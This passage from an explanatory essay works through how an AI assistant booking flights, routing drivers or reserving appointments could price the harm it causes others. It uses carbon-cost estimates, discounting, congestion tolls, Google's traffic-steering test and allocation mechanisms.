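This result depends on the airline eventually supplying a seat for every extra booking, and it probably supplies fewer. Extra demand also pushes up fares, which puts off other travellers. An airport with no spare take-off slots may have no room for another flight. If every 100 extra bookings lead to only 60 more people flying, flight A's expected effect falls to 270 kg and flight B's to 210 kg. The difference shrinks to 60 kg and the break-even price rises from $150 to $250 a tonne, so the assistant should book A even at $185 a tonne.

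The totals also change. A million bookings of A instead of B would add 60,000 tonnes rather than 100,000. At $185 a tonne, the damage would be $11.1 million against a saving of $15 million, so the cheap-flight habit would produce a net gain of $3.9 million instead of a net loss of $3.5 million. The 60% is invented, and a provider would need to multiply the listed figures by a real estimate of how airlines respond to demand. Over a million bookings, it could rely on the expected effect, because so many bookings would change many scheduling decisions.

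### What the flight figures leave out

The Travel Impact Model can't use a plane's actual route, speed, altitude or weather, which aren't known in advance. These factors matter most for contrails, the trails of ice cloud that form behind aircraft and can trap heat. According to the model's technical brief, nobody can predict an individual flight's contrail warming more than 24 hours ahead. The model instead uses estimates based on past weather. An earlier version assumed the same 4.95% chance of a persistent contrail everywhere.

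Google Flights shows the result as a band next to the carbon figure, according to Google's *How emissions are estimated*. "Low" means up to 20% more warming than the carbon dioxide alone, "medium" means 20–100% more, and "high" means over 100% more.

Those bands are wide enough to reverse the comparison between the two flights. If flight A is in the low band and flight B is in the medium band, A's warming is equivalent to 450 to 540 kg of carbon dioxide and B's to 420 to 700 kg, so B could easily be the worse choice. An assistant that uses only the carbon figure treats the contrail effect as zero for both flights.

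The bands are also harder to check than the carbon figure. Analysts can compare a carbon dioxide estimate with the fuel a plane burned, but contrail warming depends on the conditions the plane flew through. A cautious provider could price the contrail effect separately to keep its uncertainty visible. Other short-lived pollutants would still be missing. The Travel Impact Model working group concentrated on contrails because it expects them to cause more warming than the other short-lived pollutants.

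### The assistant's own electricity

Running the assistant also uses power. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) collects the figures companies have disclosed: Google reports 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a median text prompt, Microsoft Research reports 0.31 Wh for a median prompt, and OpenAI reports 0.34 Wh for an average query.

Multiplying the median electricity use per request by the number of requests underestimates the total, because a few long requests use most of the electricity. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the median request takes 0.30 Wh but the mean is 0.80 Wh, and one request in a hundred takes more than 8.6 Wh. An assistant that acts on a user's behalf may also make many calls to a language model for each message the user types. In Garland and Heneghan's scenarios, multiplying a typical figure by the number of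 visible prompts misses 70–93% of the electricity.

Direct measurements vary as widely. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 98.6 to 3,590 joules per prompt (0.03 to 1 Wh) for the graphics processor in consumer hardware. The highest figure came from a fairly small model that reasons at length before answering. These results don't apply directly to large providers, which save energy in ways such as processing many requests together. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that estimates that ignore such commercial efficiencies can be 4 to 20 times too high.

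For most bookings the uncertainty hardly matters. Suppose the assistant makes 50 calls at 0.8 Wh each while it compares flights. The calls use 40 Wh, which emits about 18 grams of carbon dioxide if a gas plant supplies all the electricity. At $185 a tonne, those emissions cost a third of a cent. The expected difference in emissions between flights A and B is more than 3,000 times larger, even at the reduced figure of 60 kg.

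Garland and Heneghan estimate that a representative Australian university now uses 17.3 megawatt-hours a year on AI requests, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1. Generating 17.3 megawatt-hours from gas emits 7.8 tonnes, as much as is added by booking A instead of B about 130 times. These figures leave out the energy for training the models and the emissions from making the hardware.

The assistant's electricity use also can't change which flight scores higher, because it's the same for both by the time the assistant compares them. But it does affect how long the assistant should keep searching. Fifty more calls are worth making if they might find a flight that emits 60 kg less, but not to choose between two brands of pasta whose emissions differ by 10 grams, unless the assistant can reuse the answer for other shoppers.

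## Estimating the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide

A provider that knows whether a booking adds 60 kg or 100 kg of carbon dioxide still needs a price per tonne. No market sets a price for the damage, so economists calculate one, called the social cost of carbon. Recent values range from about $2 to more than $1,200 a tonne. Most of that range comes from differences in a few assumptions.

### From one tonne to a stream of losses

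The calculation compares two runs of a computer model that are identical except for some extra emissions in one. The $185 used so far comes from GIVE (the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator), a 2022 model. Its developers start with a baseline path of population, income and emissions to 2300. Since nobody knows what that path will be, they draw 10,000 possible paths from a range based on statistical models and expert judgment. In the middle of the range, world population peaks at 11 billion around 2130, and emissions fall to roughly 40% of today's level by 2100.

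They then run each path again with a pulse of extra carbon dioxide in 2020. A climate model converts the pulse into warming. As a rule of thumb, the planet warms by about half a degree Celsius for every trillion tonnes emitted, so one tonne adds about half a trillionth of a degree. They divide the added damage by the size of the pulse to get a figure per tonne.

Next, a damage function converts warming into money. The simplest kind is a single equation. National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Social Cost of Carbon* gives the one in DICE, a widely used model that the economist William Nordhaus created:

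*L* = 0.003467 × *T*²

*L* is the share of world output lost in a year and *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times. Two degrees of warming reduces output by 1.4% and three degrees by 3.1%, so extra warming does more damage when the world is already hotter. Suppose that a century from now the world is 2.5 degrees warmer and produces $400 trillion a year. Each further degree would then add losses at a rate of about 1.7% of output, or $7 trillion a year. The half a trillionth of a degree added by one tonne therefore costs about $3.50 that year. The tonne also does damage in every other year that it keeps the planet warmer.

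GIVE adds up damage in four sectors instead. Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the $185, agriculture for $84, energy use in buildings for $9 and sea-level rise for $2. The agricultural figure is especially uncertain. Its 5–95% range runs from a benefit of $23 to a loss of $263, partly because extra carbon dioxide can help crops grow.

### Discounting to the present

The $3.50 loss occurs a century from now, so the model discounts it to its present value. At a discount rate *r*, the model divides a loss *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2% and $52 at 3%. At the same rates, the $3.50 loss is worth 48 cents and 18 cents. The social cost of carbon is the sum of these discounted losses over all the years.

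Economists usually set the rate with a formula called the Ramsey rule, after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *ρ* (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a loss counts each year simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*. *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about *η*%. The preferred values in GIVE are 0.2% for *ρ* and 1.24 for *η*. If consumption grows by 1.45% a year, the discount rate is 0.2% + 1.24 × 1.45%, or 2%.

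Growth accounts for nearly all of the discounting in that sum. Pure time preference alone would reduce the $1,000 only to $819 over a century. The rest of the fall to $138 comes from assuming that people will be about four times richer and will miss each dollar less. If growth were only 0.5% a year, the discount rate would drop to 0.82% and the same loss would be worth $442 today. GIVE recalculates the rate along each of its 10,000 paths, so damage counts for more in futures where people stay poorer.

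The table shows how much the choice matters. Its second column uses a constant rate, while GIVE's rates apply to the first decade and then change with growth.

| Discount rate | $1,000 of damage in 100 years, today | GIVE's mean per tonne | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 | $308 | $94–$626 |
| 2% | $138 | $185 | $44–$413 |
| 2.5% | $85 | $118 | $23–$280 |
| 3% | $52 | $80 | $12–$197 |

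GIVE's developers also worked out why their figure is so much higher than the $44 they got from a 2016 version of DICE. Newer climate and population modelling, with a 3% discount rate, raised it to $59. New damage functions raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185. In that sequence, the lower discount rate added $105, compared with $36 from all the earlier changes combined.

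### What the literature as a whole suggests

GIVE's range of $44 to $413 reflects uncertainty about one model's inputs, but not the chance that the model has the wrong structure or leaves out important kinds of damage. Comparing many models gives some idea of how much such errors matter.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The mean was $132 a tonne after they cut off the extreme values. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies, who thought the published estimates were too low because they covered too few model structures, left out damage and used high discount rates. Moore and her colleagues then trained a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) to predict an estimate from the assumptions behind it, and used it to generate the estimates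 the literature might contain if its assumptions matched the surveyed researchers' views. The mean rose to $283, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874.

If flight A adds only 60 kg more carbon dioxide than flight B, the break-even price is $250 a tonne, so raising the price from $185 to $283 would switch the booking from A to B.

*Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) uses a larger collection of 14,152 estimates from 446 papers, including books and reports. Tol used regression instead of random forests, which he considers less suited to extrapolating beyond the data. He then asked how the estimates would change if their assumptions matched separate research on those assumptions. He also concludes that the published estimates are too low, mainly because they assume too much impatience (*ρ*). The median estimate rises by about $6, $15 or $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, depending on which of three sources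 is used for *ρ*. Research on *η* offsets some of this, with one review of the evidence lowering the median by $14.

Tol's combined correction is only about $8 at the median, while Moore and colleagues' raises the mean by $151. The gap is partly because a few very high estimates pull up a mean much more than a median. Tol's correction grows to $38 at the 95th percentile, though with a standard error of $29. Tol adjusts *ρ*, *η* and the damage from 2.5 degrees of warming, while Moore and her co-authors also adjust the structure of the models, including whether damage to an economy persists. Someone who accepts Tol's correction to the discount rate could therefore still reach a number near $283 by changing how the models treat damage.

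Tol reports prices in dollars per tonne of *carbon*, and the figures above have been converted to dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule 44, so a tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and dividing a price per tonne of carbon by 3.67 gives the price per tonne of carbon dioxide. Tol's mean of around $400 is therefore about $109 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If an engineer enters 400 by mistake, the assistant charges $40 for flight A's extra 100 kg instead of $10.90 and wrongly books flight B.

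Specialists seem to confuse tonnes of carbon with tonnes of carbon dioxide too. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, write that the first Trump administration cut the official American estimate from $43 to $3–5 per tonne of carbon, but those look like prices per tonne of carbon dioxide.

### Lasting harm and falling vulnerability

The highest recent estimates come from studies in which heat does lasting harm to an economy. Suppose each hot year cuts a country's output by 1%. After thirty hot years in a row, output is 1% below normal if the economy recovers from each one before the next, and 26% below if it never recovers.

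Marshall Burke and colleagues at Stanford published *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* in *Nature* in March 2026. They used climate models to link emissions to warming, and past data to link warming to economic output. In those data, the effects of a very hot year persist for a long time, according to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026). Counting these delayed effects nearly quintupled the study's estimate of the damage attributable to the oil company Saudi Aramco's emissions from 1988 to 2015.

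*The costs of climate change* (Nature Asia, 2026) estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 did $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Sukhoi, 2026) gives a social cost of $1,013 a tonne at a 2% discount rate. Even that figure excludes biodiversity and the loss of cultural homelands, and underweights sea-level rise.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) use a different method and estimate the cost at more than $1,200 a tonne. They measure how a country's output changes when the whole planet is unusually hot, rather than when that country is, as studies usually do. Energy Monitor reports that an earlier version of their paper put the cost at over $1,000 using global temperature but only $151 using local temperature. One explanation is that global heat brings extreme wind and rain that a country's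 own temperature doesn't reflect.

However, there is only one global average temperature per year, no matter how many countries the data cover. That makes it hard to separate the effect of heat from anything else that affected the world economy at the same time. EDHEC Climate Institute considers the method useful for checking whether local studies miss shared shocks, but points out that it obscures differences between places.

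At the other extreme, Agarwala and Tol assume that people become less vulnerable as they get richer, so that doubling income cuts the share of output lost to a given amount of warming by about 22%. They estimate $7 per tonne of carbon, or $1.91 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and say this assumption is the main reason their figure is low. At that price, flight A's extra 100 kg costs 19 cents.

They also say that an influential 2015 model by Burke and others is misspecified, overstating damage in hot countries and understating it in cold ones. The 2026 study reports that the link between temperature and output has been stable for 60 years, even though the world got much richer. I find this fairly persuasive evidence against assuming a large fall in vulnerability, but 60 years of mostly mild warming can't rule out faster adaptation later. Burke and his co-authors found that faster adaptation could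 cut future damage substantially.

Estimates that add up damage from each sector have moved in both directions. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 study by Frances Moore and others that added lost labour productivity to its model for the first time. This raised the cost by $41 a tonne, with a 90% confidence interval of $1 to $108. But newer evidence on crops cut agricultural damage from $95 to $29, so the total fell from $204 to $179. *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles* (van Deelen, 2026) covers a study in which counting damage to the ocean roughly doubles the cost.

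### Objections to long horizons and low discount rates

Some critics think the calculation requires more foresight than forecasters have. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that wants the social cost of carbon kept out of energy policy, compares predicting the world 300 years from now to predicting today's world in 1725.

GIVE's developers sample so many paths because they don't claim to know what 2300 will look like. But the width of their range partly supports the critics. Average growth in income per person runs from 0.17% to 2.7% a year, which would make the world of 2300 anywhere from 1.6 to about 1,700 times as rich as today's. A better reply to the critics is that the high estimates don't all depend on distant centuries. The *Nature* study's estimate of $1,013 counts damage only up to 2100.

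The Center also objects to low discount rates. American government guidance in 1992 recommended 7%. At that rate, $1 billion of damage in 300 years is worth $1.53 today, compared with about $141,000 at 3%. The argument for a high rate is that if investments return 7%, society could invest the money it would have spent on cutting emissions and leave future people better off than the cuts would.

That works only if somebody makes the investment and the people harmed receive the proceeds. A user who saves $15 by taking flight A is unlikely to put the money in a fund for people in 2126. GIVE's developers defend the 2% rate with real interest rates over the past 30 years and a survey of economists. Tol's sources on impatience also support lower rates than the literature uses, though he warns that two of them are small, unrepresentative surveys and that the other measures how people discount their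 own money over short periods.

Another objection is that future people will be richer, so the present generation would be sacrificing for people who need it less. The Center notes that consumption per person in DICE is projected to be 360% higher in 2100 than in 2020. But the Ramsey rule already allows for this through *ηg*. With GIVE's *η* of 1.24, a dollar lost by someone that much richer counts for about 15 cents. Anyone who thinks 15 cents is too much can argue for a higher *η*, which would lower the price but not eliminate it. Average growth can also mislead, because much of the lost labour productivity falls in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa, on people who may be poorer than today's air travellers. Equity weights can correct for that.

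The Center concedes that imperfect money values for such harms are "better than nothing", but says they become arbitrary when a decision depends on small differences between them. The criticism is fair for flights A and B, whose break-even price of $150 lies well inside GIVE's range, but not for choices whose break-even price falls outside it.

### Pricing a tonne by the cost of meeting a target

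An alternative method starts from a chosen target, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, instead of an estimate of damage. An analyst works out the price that would achieve the target at the lowest cost. This price is the marginal abatement cost, the cost of eliminating the last tonne that must be cut to meet the target. It is also a shadow price, because it equals the amount society would save if the limit allowed one more tonne.

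Suppose a country has four ways to cut its emissions:

| Measure | Possible cut (million tonnes) | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Insulating buildings | 30 | $40 |
| Closing coal plants | 20 | $90 |
| Electrifying factories | 20 | $160 |
| Removing carbon dioxide from the air | 30 | $400 |

To cut 60 million tonnes, the country needs all of the insulation and coal closures and half of the factory measures, so the price is $160 a tonne. An assistant using that price books flight B if it avoids 100 kg for $15, because $150 a tonne is cheaper than electrifying another factory. If B avoids only 60 kg, the $15 works out to $250 a tonne, and the country can make the cut more cheaply elsewhere.

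If the country tightens its target to 80 million tonnes, the price rises to $400. If engineers then halve the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air, the price falls to $200. The damage from a tonne is the same throughout. The two methods give the same price only when the last cut needed to meet the target costs as much as the damage it prevents. A stricter target puts the price above the damage from a tonne, and a looser one puts it below.

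*Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* models the carbon price needed to reach net zero in the United States, but uses a separate social cost of carbon to value the damage avoided.

A target can also change an estimate of the social cost of carbon itself. In the 2023 version of DICE, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* reports $66 a tonne on the baseline path, $50 on the path that best balances the costs of cutting emissions against the damage, and $76 on a path that holds warming to 2 degrees. The baseline figure is higher than the $50 figure because the baseline path is hotter, and an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world. The 2-degree path has the highest figure, even though it limits warming, because the model treats a strict limit as though damage shot up once the world crossed it, which raises the cost of every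 tonne that brings the limit closer.

The target method appeals to people who distrust forecasts of damage over centuries, since it needs only the cost of cutting emissions over the next few decades. Those costs are uncertain too, especially for technologies that hardly exist yet. The method also doesn't show whether the target is a good one. A government that sets its target by weighing costs against damage still needs an estimate of the damage, and if it sets the target by political bargaining, the price reflects that bargain. A damage-based price per tonne is the same wherever the user lives, but an assistant using a target-based price to book a flight from Paris to Tokyo would need to know whose target to use.

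## Charging for congestion in navigation and scheduling

A single carbon price can cover every trip, but delay needs a different price for each road and hour, because an extra car delays nobody on an empty road and thousands on a full one. Delay is easier to price in other ways, because the harm is over within hours and a navigation provider can see it in its own traffic data.

### Two roads and 4,000 drivers

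In a version of an example from Pigou, 4,000 drivers choose each morning between two roads into a city. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 60 × (users / 4,000) minutes, which is 15 minutes with 1,000 drivers and 60 with all 4,000. Since the bridge can never take longer than the ring road, every driver picks it and spends 60 minutes.

If half of them took the ring road instead, they would still spend 60 minutes, but the 2,000 drivers left on the bridge would cross in 30. The total would fall from 4,000 hours to 3,000, and nobody would be worse off. No other split gives a lower total. Each extra driver on the bridge slows every crossing by 0.015 minutes (60/4,000). With 2,000 users, one more driver delays the others by 30 minutes in total and spends 30 minutes crossing, so the combined time equals the 60 minutes the ring road would take. Above 2,000 users, an extra crossing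 adds more than 60 minutes to the total.

The marginal-cost toll is a charge on each traveller equal to the delay that traveller adds for everyone else. It equals the number of users times the slope of the travel time, here 2,000 × 0.015, or 30 minutes. At $20 an hour, that is $10. A driver then compares 60 minutes on the ring road with 30 minutes and $10 on the bridge, and has no reason to prefer either. Other tolls give these results:

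| Toll on the bridge | Drivers on the bridge | Bridge crossing | Total for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 60 min | 4,000 hours |
| 15 min ($5) | 3,000 | 45 min | 3,250 hours |
| 30 min ($10) | 2,000 | 30 min | 3,000 hours |
| 45 min ($15) | 1,000 | 15 min | 3,250 hours |
| 60 min ($20) | 0 | – | 4,000 hours |

An engineer who measured the damage on the jammed bridge would get 4,000 × 0.015, or 60 minutes. A fixed toll of that size would empty the bridge and save no time. The toll has to match the damage at the traffic level the toll itself produces, so a provider should start with a low toll and recalculate it as drivers change routes.

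Half the correct toll still brings three-quarters of the gain, because the first drivers to leave the bridge reduce delays for the most people. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled central routing in cities and similarly found that giving moderate weight to the social good was enough to cut total travel time significantly.

Measured in travel time, the price of anarchy here is 4,000/3,000, or 4/3. The ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its number of users. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher limit of about 2.15 for a more realistic formula in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. But on the real road networks tested in the paper, the ratio was only 1.014 to 1.094 at normal demand, and at most 1.20 when demand shifted. Ideal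 routing would therefore cut total travel time on those networks by 1.4% to 8.6% at normal demand.

The fourth-power formula makes the toll easy to estimate:

travel time = empty-road time × (1 + *b* × (users / capacity)⁴)

Multiplying the slope of this formula by the number of drivers gives four times each driver's delay. If a road takes 10 minutes when empty and 12 in traffic, one more car adds 8 minutes to the others' combined travel time, worth $2.67. A navigation provider already knows both travel times, so it doesn't need *b* or the road's capacity, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumed fourth power.

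Selfish routing can even make a new road lengthen everyone's trip. Suppose there are two routes into the city, each combining a bridge like the one above with a ring road. Drivers split evenly and spend 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. The city then opens an instant shortcut that lets them use both bridges and no ring road. Everyone takes it, both bridges fill up, and the trip takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes. No driver can do better by going back to the old route, which now also takes 120 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, and *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) notes that such a network reaches the 4/3 limit. An assistant that recommends the same shortcut to all its users can slow all of them down in this way. A toll on each bridge equivalent to 30 minutes of travel time removes the shortcut's advantage.

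### Adding the toll without collecting it

A navigation assistant can apply the toll without charging drivers, by adding 30 minutes to the bridge's travel time when it ranks the routes. The two roads then score the same, so the provider has to split its users between them itself, perhaps at random, because the bridge would be empty if every copy of the assistant chose the ring road.

Without payment, the drivers on the bridge get their 30-minute advantage for free. Random assignment cuts everyone's average trip over a year from 60 minutes to 45, which is a good reason to accept the scheme. But on any given morning, a driver sent to the ring road could save 30 minutes by ignoring the assistant.

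*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) models this temptation by assuming that users follow a recommendation unless another route would save them more than some tolerance. If drivers on the two roads tolerate a loss of 5 minutes, the provider can send only 333 of them round the ring road. The bridge then takes 55 minutes, and the drivers save about 306 of the possible 1,000 hours. With no tolerance, the provider can't divert anyone. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that recommendations make no difference to fully rational drivers in games of this kind, but add that real drivers clearly respond to navigation apps.

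The problem is harder when drivers value time differently. Suppose half of the 4,000 value an hour at $10 and half at $30. If the provider splits them at random, their total travel time is worth $60,000. If it gives the bridge to the $30 drivers, the total falls to $50,000. A real toll of $15 would sort them this way, since half an hour is worth $15 to one group and $5 to the other.

An unpaid penalty cannot do this. A user who tells the assistant that an hour is worth $100 is routed over the bridge every day without paying. Even if everyone is honest, the $10 drivers, who probably earn less, take the ring road every morning without compensation. A provider that values everyone's time at $20 an hour avoids both problems but gives up the $10,000 that sorting would have saved.

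Real tolls also persuade some people not to drive. According to Carissimo and colleagues, road pricing works mainly by reducing the number of trips and much less by moving drivers to better routes, so its success depends heavily on public transport. A navigation app that assumes the user will drive would miss most of this benefit. An assistant that plans the whole journey could capture some of it by including the $10 when it compares driving now with taking the train or leaving an hour later.

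### When the assistant serves only some drivers

Suppose the assistant serves 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers and sends all of them round the ring road. The bridge then takes 45 minutes, and total travel time falls to 3,250 hours. This achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, but all of it goes to the other 3,000 drivers, who save 15 minutes each, while the assistant's users still spend 60 minutes on the road.

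The gain can also vanish when other drivers respond to the assistant's routing. If the ring road takes 45 minutes instead of 60, selfish drivers split between the roads, with 3,000 on the bridge and 1,000 on the ring road. When the assistant moves its users off the bridge, other drivers leave the ring road and take their places until the bridge takes 45 minutes again. Travel times therefore don't improve unless the assistant serves more than 1,000 drivers.

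| Share of drivers served | Total if the ring road takes 60 min | Total if the ring road takes 45 min |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| 25% | 3,250 hours | 3,000 hours |
| 50% | 3,000 hours | 2,500 hours |
| All | 3,000 hours | 2,438 hours |

The delay per extra car also depends on this. With 3,000 people on the bridge, one more delays the others by a total of 45 minutes, rather than 30. An assistant with few users should therefore base its charge on the traffic it expects, which may be much heavier than the ideal.

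Rival platforms create a different problem. In Wang and Anastasopoulos's model, each platform minimises the total travel time of its own users and ignores the delay they cause to everyone else. Two platforms with 2,000 users each would both send 1,333 over the bridge, and travel time would total 3,111 hours. With four platforms the total would be 3,360 hours. With very many it would approach the 4,000 hours of selfish routing, because each platform would count almost none of the delay it causes. In their Braess network example, more tolerant users could reduce total travel time, but it could still stay above the minimum.

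They assume that users never change platform. In practice, a platform that lengthened its users' trips to speed up trips for a competitor's users would risk losing customers, so every platform has a reason to leave the toll out unless its rivals add one too.

### Google's test in ten cities

Google tested this kind of steering on real roads for six months in ten large American cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, whose full results appeared in *Nature Cities*. In each city, the researchers chose roughly 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic and raised their perceived cost in Google Maps, so that the app favoured alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

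The altered routing ran across the whole city on one day, and the ordinary routing ran on the next. If the experiment had instead rerouted a random half of the drivers each day, the other half would also have benefited from the emptier roads. The diverted drivers would then have looked worse off than the others, even if the scheme had helped everyone.

The change altered under 2% of trips. On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2% and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5–1.0%. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. The 0.35% gain matters more, because Google could have sped up 100 segments just by moving the jams elsewhere.

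unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026) reports that the detours added about 30 seconds on average and that the largest gain on targeted segments was 4.6%, in Los Angeles. If 2% of trips lose 30 seconds, the loss averages 0.6 seconds over all trips. A 20-minute trip entirely on affected segments would gain about 4 seconds. So the total time saved probably exceeds the time lost if a typical trip spends more than about a seventh of its time on those segments.

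Arora and Kreidieh don't say how large a penalty they added to a segment, or whether it equalled the delay each car causes. So the experiment supports the method of steering, but it doesn't help a provider choose between a $5 and a $10 penalty. Google didn't put a price on carbon dioxide. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the faster traffic could save thousands of tonnes of it per city each year, but iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out that this figure was calculated, not measured.

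The penalty also left out any extra trips that faster roads might attract. According to unwire.hk, Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the paper, told reporters that the team kept its changes marginal to avoid drawing more people into their cars. Alternating days would be a poor way to detect that effect, since few people would change their habits for a road that is slightly faster every other day.

### When most drivers follow an app

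Ordinary navigation apps don't charge for the delay their users cause, and simulations suggest that this matters more as more people use the apps. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*. They sent a share of the cars along routes recommended by Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox or TomTom, and raised that share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with small errors to imitate human judgment.

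At low adoption, the navigation apps spread traffic out slightly. Once somewhere between 25% and 50% of cars used them, they began to concentrate it, and at full adoption cars used up to 14% fewer road segments. In heavy traffic, the apps generally reduced emissions when few drivers followed them, but for most services this benefit faded somewhere between 60% and 80% adoption. In Rome, Bing Maps routes eventually raised emissions 9.1% above the level with no app.

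TomTom's eco-routing accounts for the fuel that the user's car burns, but not the extra fuel that other cars burn in the queue behind it. An assistant that priced only its own user's emissions would make the same mistake.

Milan is a partial exception. Google Maps and TomTom kept reducing emissions there up to full adoption, by 19–22%, perhaps because they drew traffic onto major roads with spare capacity. The simulations may also overestimate how much traffic concentrates, because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on typical traffic, whereas an app with live data would send some drivers elsewhere once a jam formed. Even so, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) models dynamic routing and reports that traffic improves when 30–60% of drivers follow it, with the best balance at 40%.

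These findings are compatible with Google's because the simulated apps don't penalize routes for the congestion they cause other drivers, whereas Google added such a penalty at its worst bottlenecks. Omitting the penalty does little harm if a provider guides a small share of traffic, but it does more if the provider guides most of a city's drivers.

### Charging stations and appointments

The same toll applies to queues. Suppose a charging station has four ports and each car takes half an hour, so a port becomes free every 7.5 minutes. A car that arrives at the start of a busy spell, with 12 more to come before the queue clears, makes each of those 12 wait 7.5 minutes longer. The total delay is 90 minutes, or $30 if drivers' time is valued at $20 an hour. The last car delays nobody, even though it may wait much longer than the first.

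An assistant that considered only its user's wait would wrongly rush to arrive early. If it also counted the toll, it would wait until the congested spell was nearly over, unless the delay cost the user more than $30.

Other resources, such as charging ports, parking spaces and landing slots, have a fixed capacity. In *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) model these resources for users who want different things, not just the fastest route. They show that self-interested users reach the best allocation if each resource carries a marginal-cost charge for delay and a separate price for its limited capacity. They assume that a person's benefit equals the value of the outcome minus the cost of congestion, and they do not test the result on real bookings.

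The capacity price is a shadow price, the value of one more place. Suppose a clinic has one appointment at 9 a.m. and three patients want it. Compared with their next-best times, the appointment is worth $50 to Ana, $30 to Ben and $10 to Carla. A second appointment would go to Ben, so the capacity price is $30. If Carla's assistant checks the clinic's calendar every second, it will book the appointment first, and Ana will lose $50 of value. With a $30 penalty, the assistant would leave the appointment for someone who needs it more. When the clinic has empty places, the price is zero.

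### Charges when nobody knows the delay formula

Setting any of these tolls requires knowing how delay responds to traffic, or how much other people want a place. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) points out that a Pigouvian tax needs a central authority that can estimate the price of the harm fairly accurately and make people pay it.

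A correct toll can also go out of date when demand changes. Paul and colleagues add a fixed penalty to bottlenecks, which are links that join well-connected junctions and have few short detours. They identify these links from the road map alone. In their tests, the penalty brought traffic on the bottlenecks up to 29% closer to the ideal but changed the worst-case cost by less than 0.25%. This might be useful to a road authority that rarely revises its tolls, but a navigation provider could instead recalculate every few minutes.

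The provider could also find the toll by trial and error. Without knowing anything about the bridge, it could try the five tolls in the first table, measure the total travel time under each, and keep the 30-minute toll. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of search for groups of AI agents that learn from rewards. It adds a central "tax planner", which observes what all the agents do, taxes a share of each agent's reward and redistributes the proceeds as allowances. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so training pushes it towards taxes that raise that total.

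Hua and colleagues prove that the resulting charges approximate the ideal Pigouvian tax, though the proof ignores some of the ways the agents influence one another. They report higher total rewards than competing methods in two simulated games, including Cleanup, in which agents collect apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. Real traffic would be much harder, because the planner needs everyone's gains and losses in a single unit and learns partly from bad guesses, which on a real bridge would make thousands of people late. A provider would do better to train the planner in a simulator first, or to make small changes as Google did.

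The clinic has a different problem, because only the patients know what the 9 a.m. appointment is worth to them. Ng and colleagues build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Everyone reports a value for each outcome, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total, and each person pays the loss their presence causes the others. Ana gets the appointment and pays $30, because Ben would otherwise have had it. Ben and Carla pay nothing.

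Ana can't gain by lying. If she claims that the appointment is worth $500, she still pays $30, and if she claims $20, she loses it to Ben. Carla could win by claiming $60, but she would have to pay $50 for something worth $10 to her. The payment keeps them honest, so a provider that only subtracts a penalty in its assistant's objective can't use the mechanism as it stands.

Ng and colleagues' extension of the idea to agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go remains a proposal. Applying it to a city's traffic would require knowing every driver's valuation and recalculating the best routes once for each driver, with that driver left out. In the two-road example, all that work would produce the same charges as the simple toll, 30 minutes for each driver on the bridge and nothing for those on the ring road.

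## Depletion and provider-wide harm budgets

The $30 price on the clinic's appointment came from a limit on places that morning, not an estimate of damage. With groundwater or fish, use today also affects what is available later, because a unit someone takes today is missing tomorrow. A price can make today's user pay for that loss.

### The price of taking a unit now

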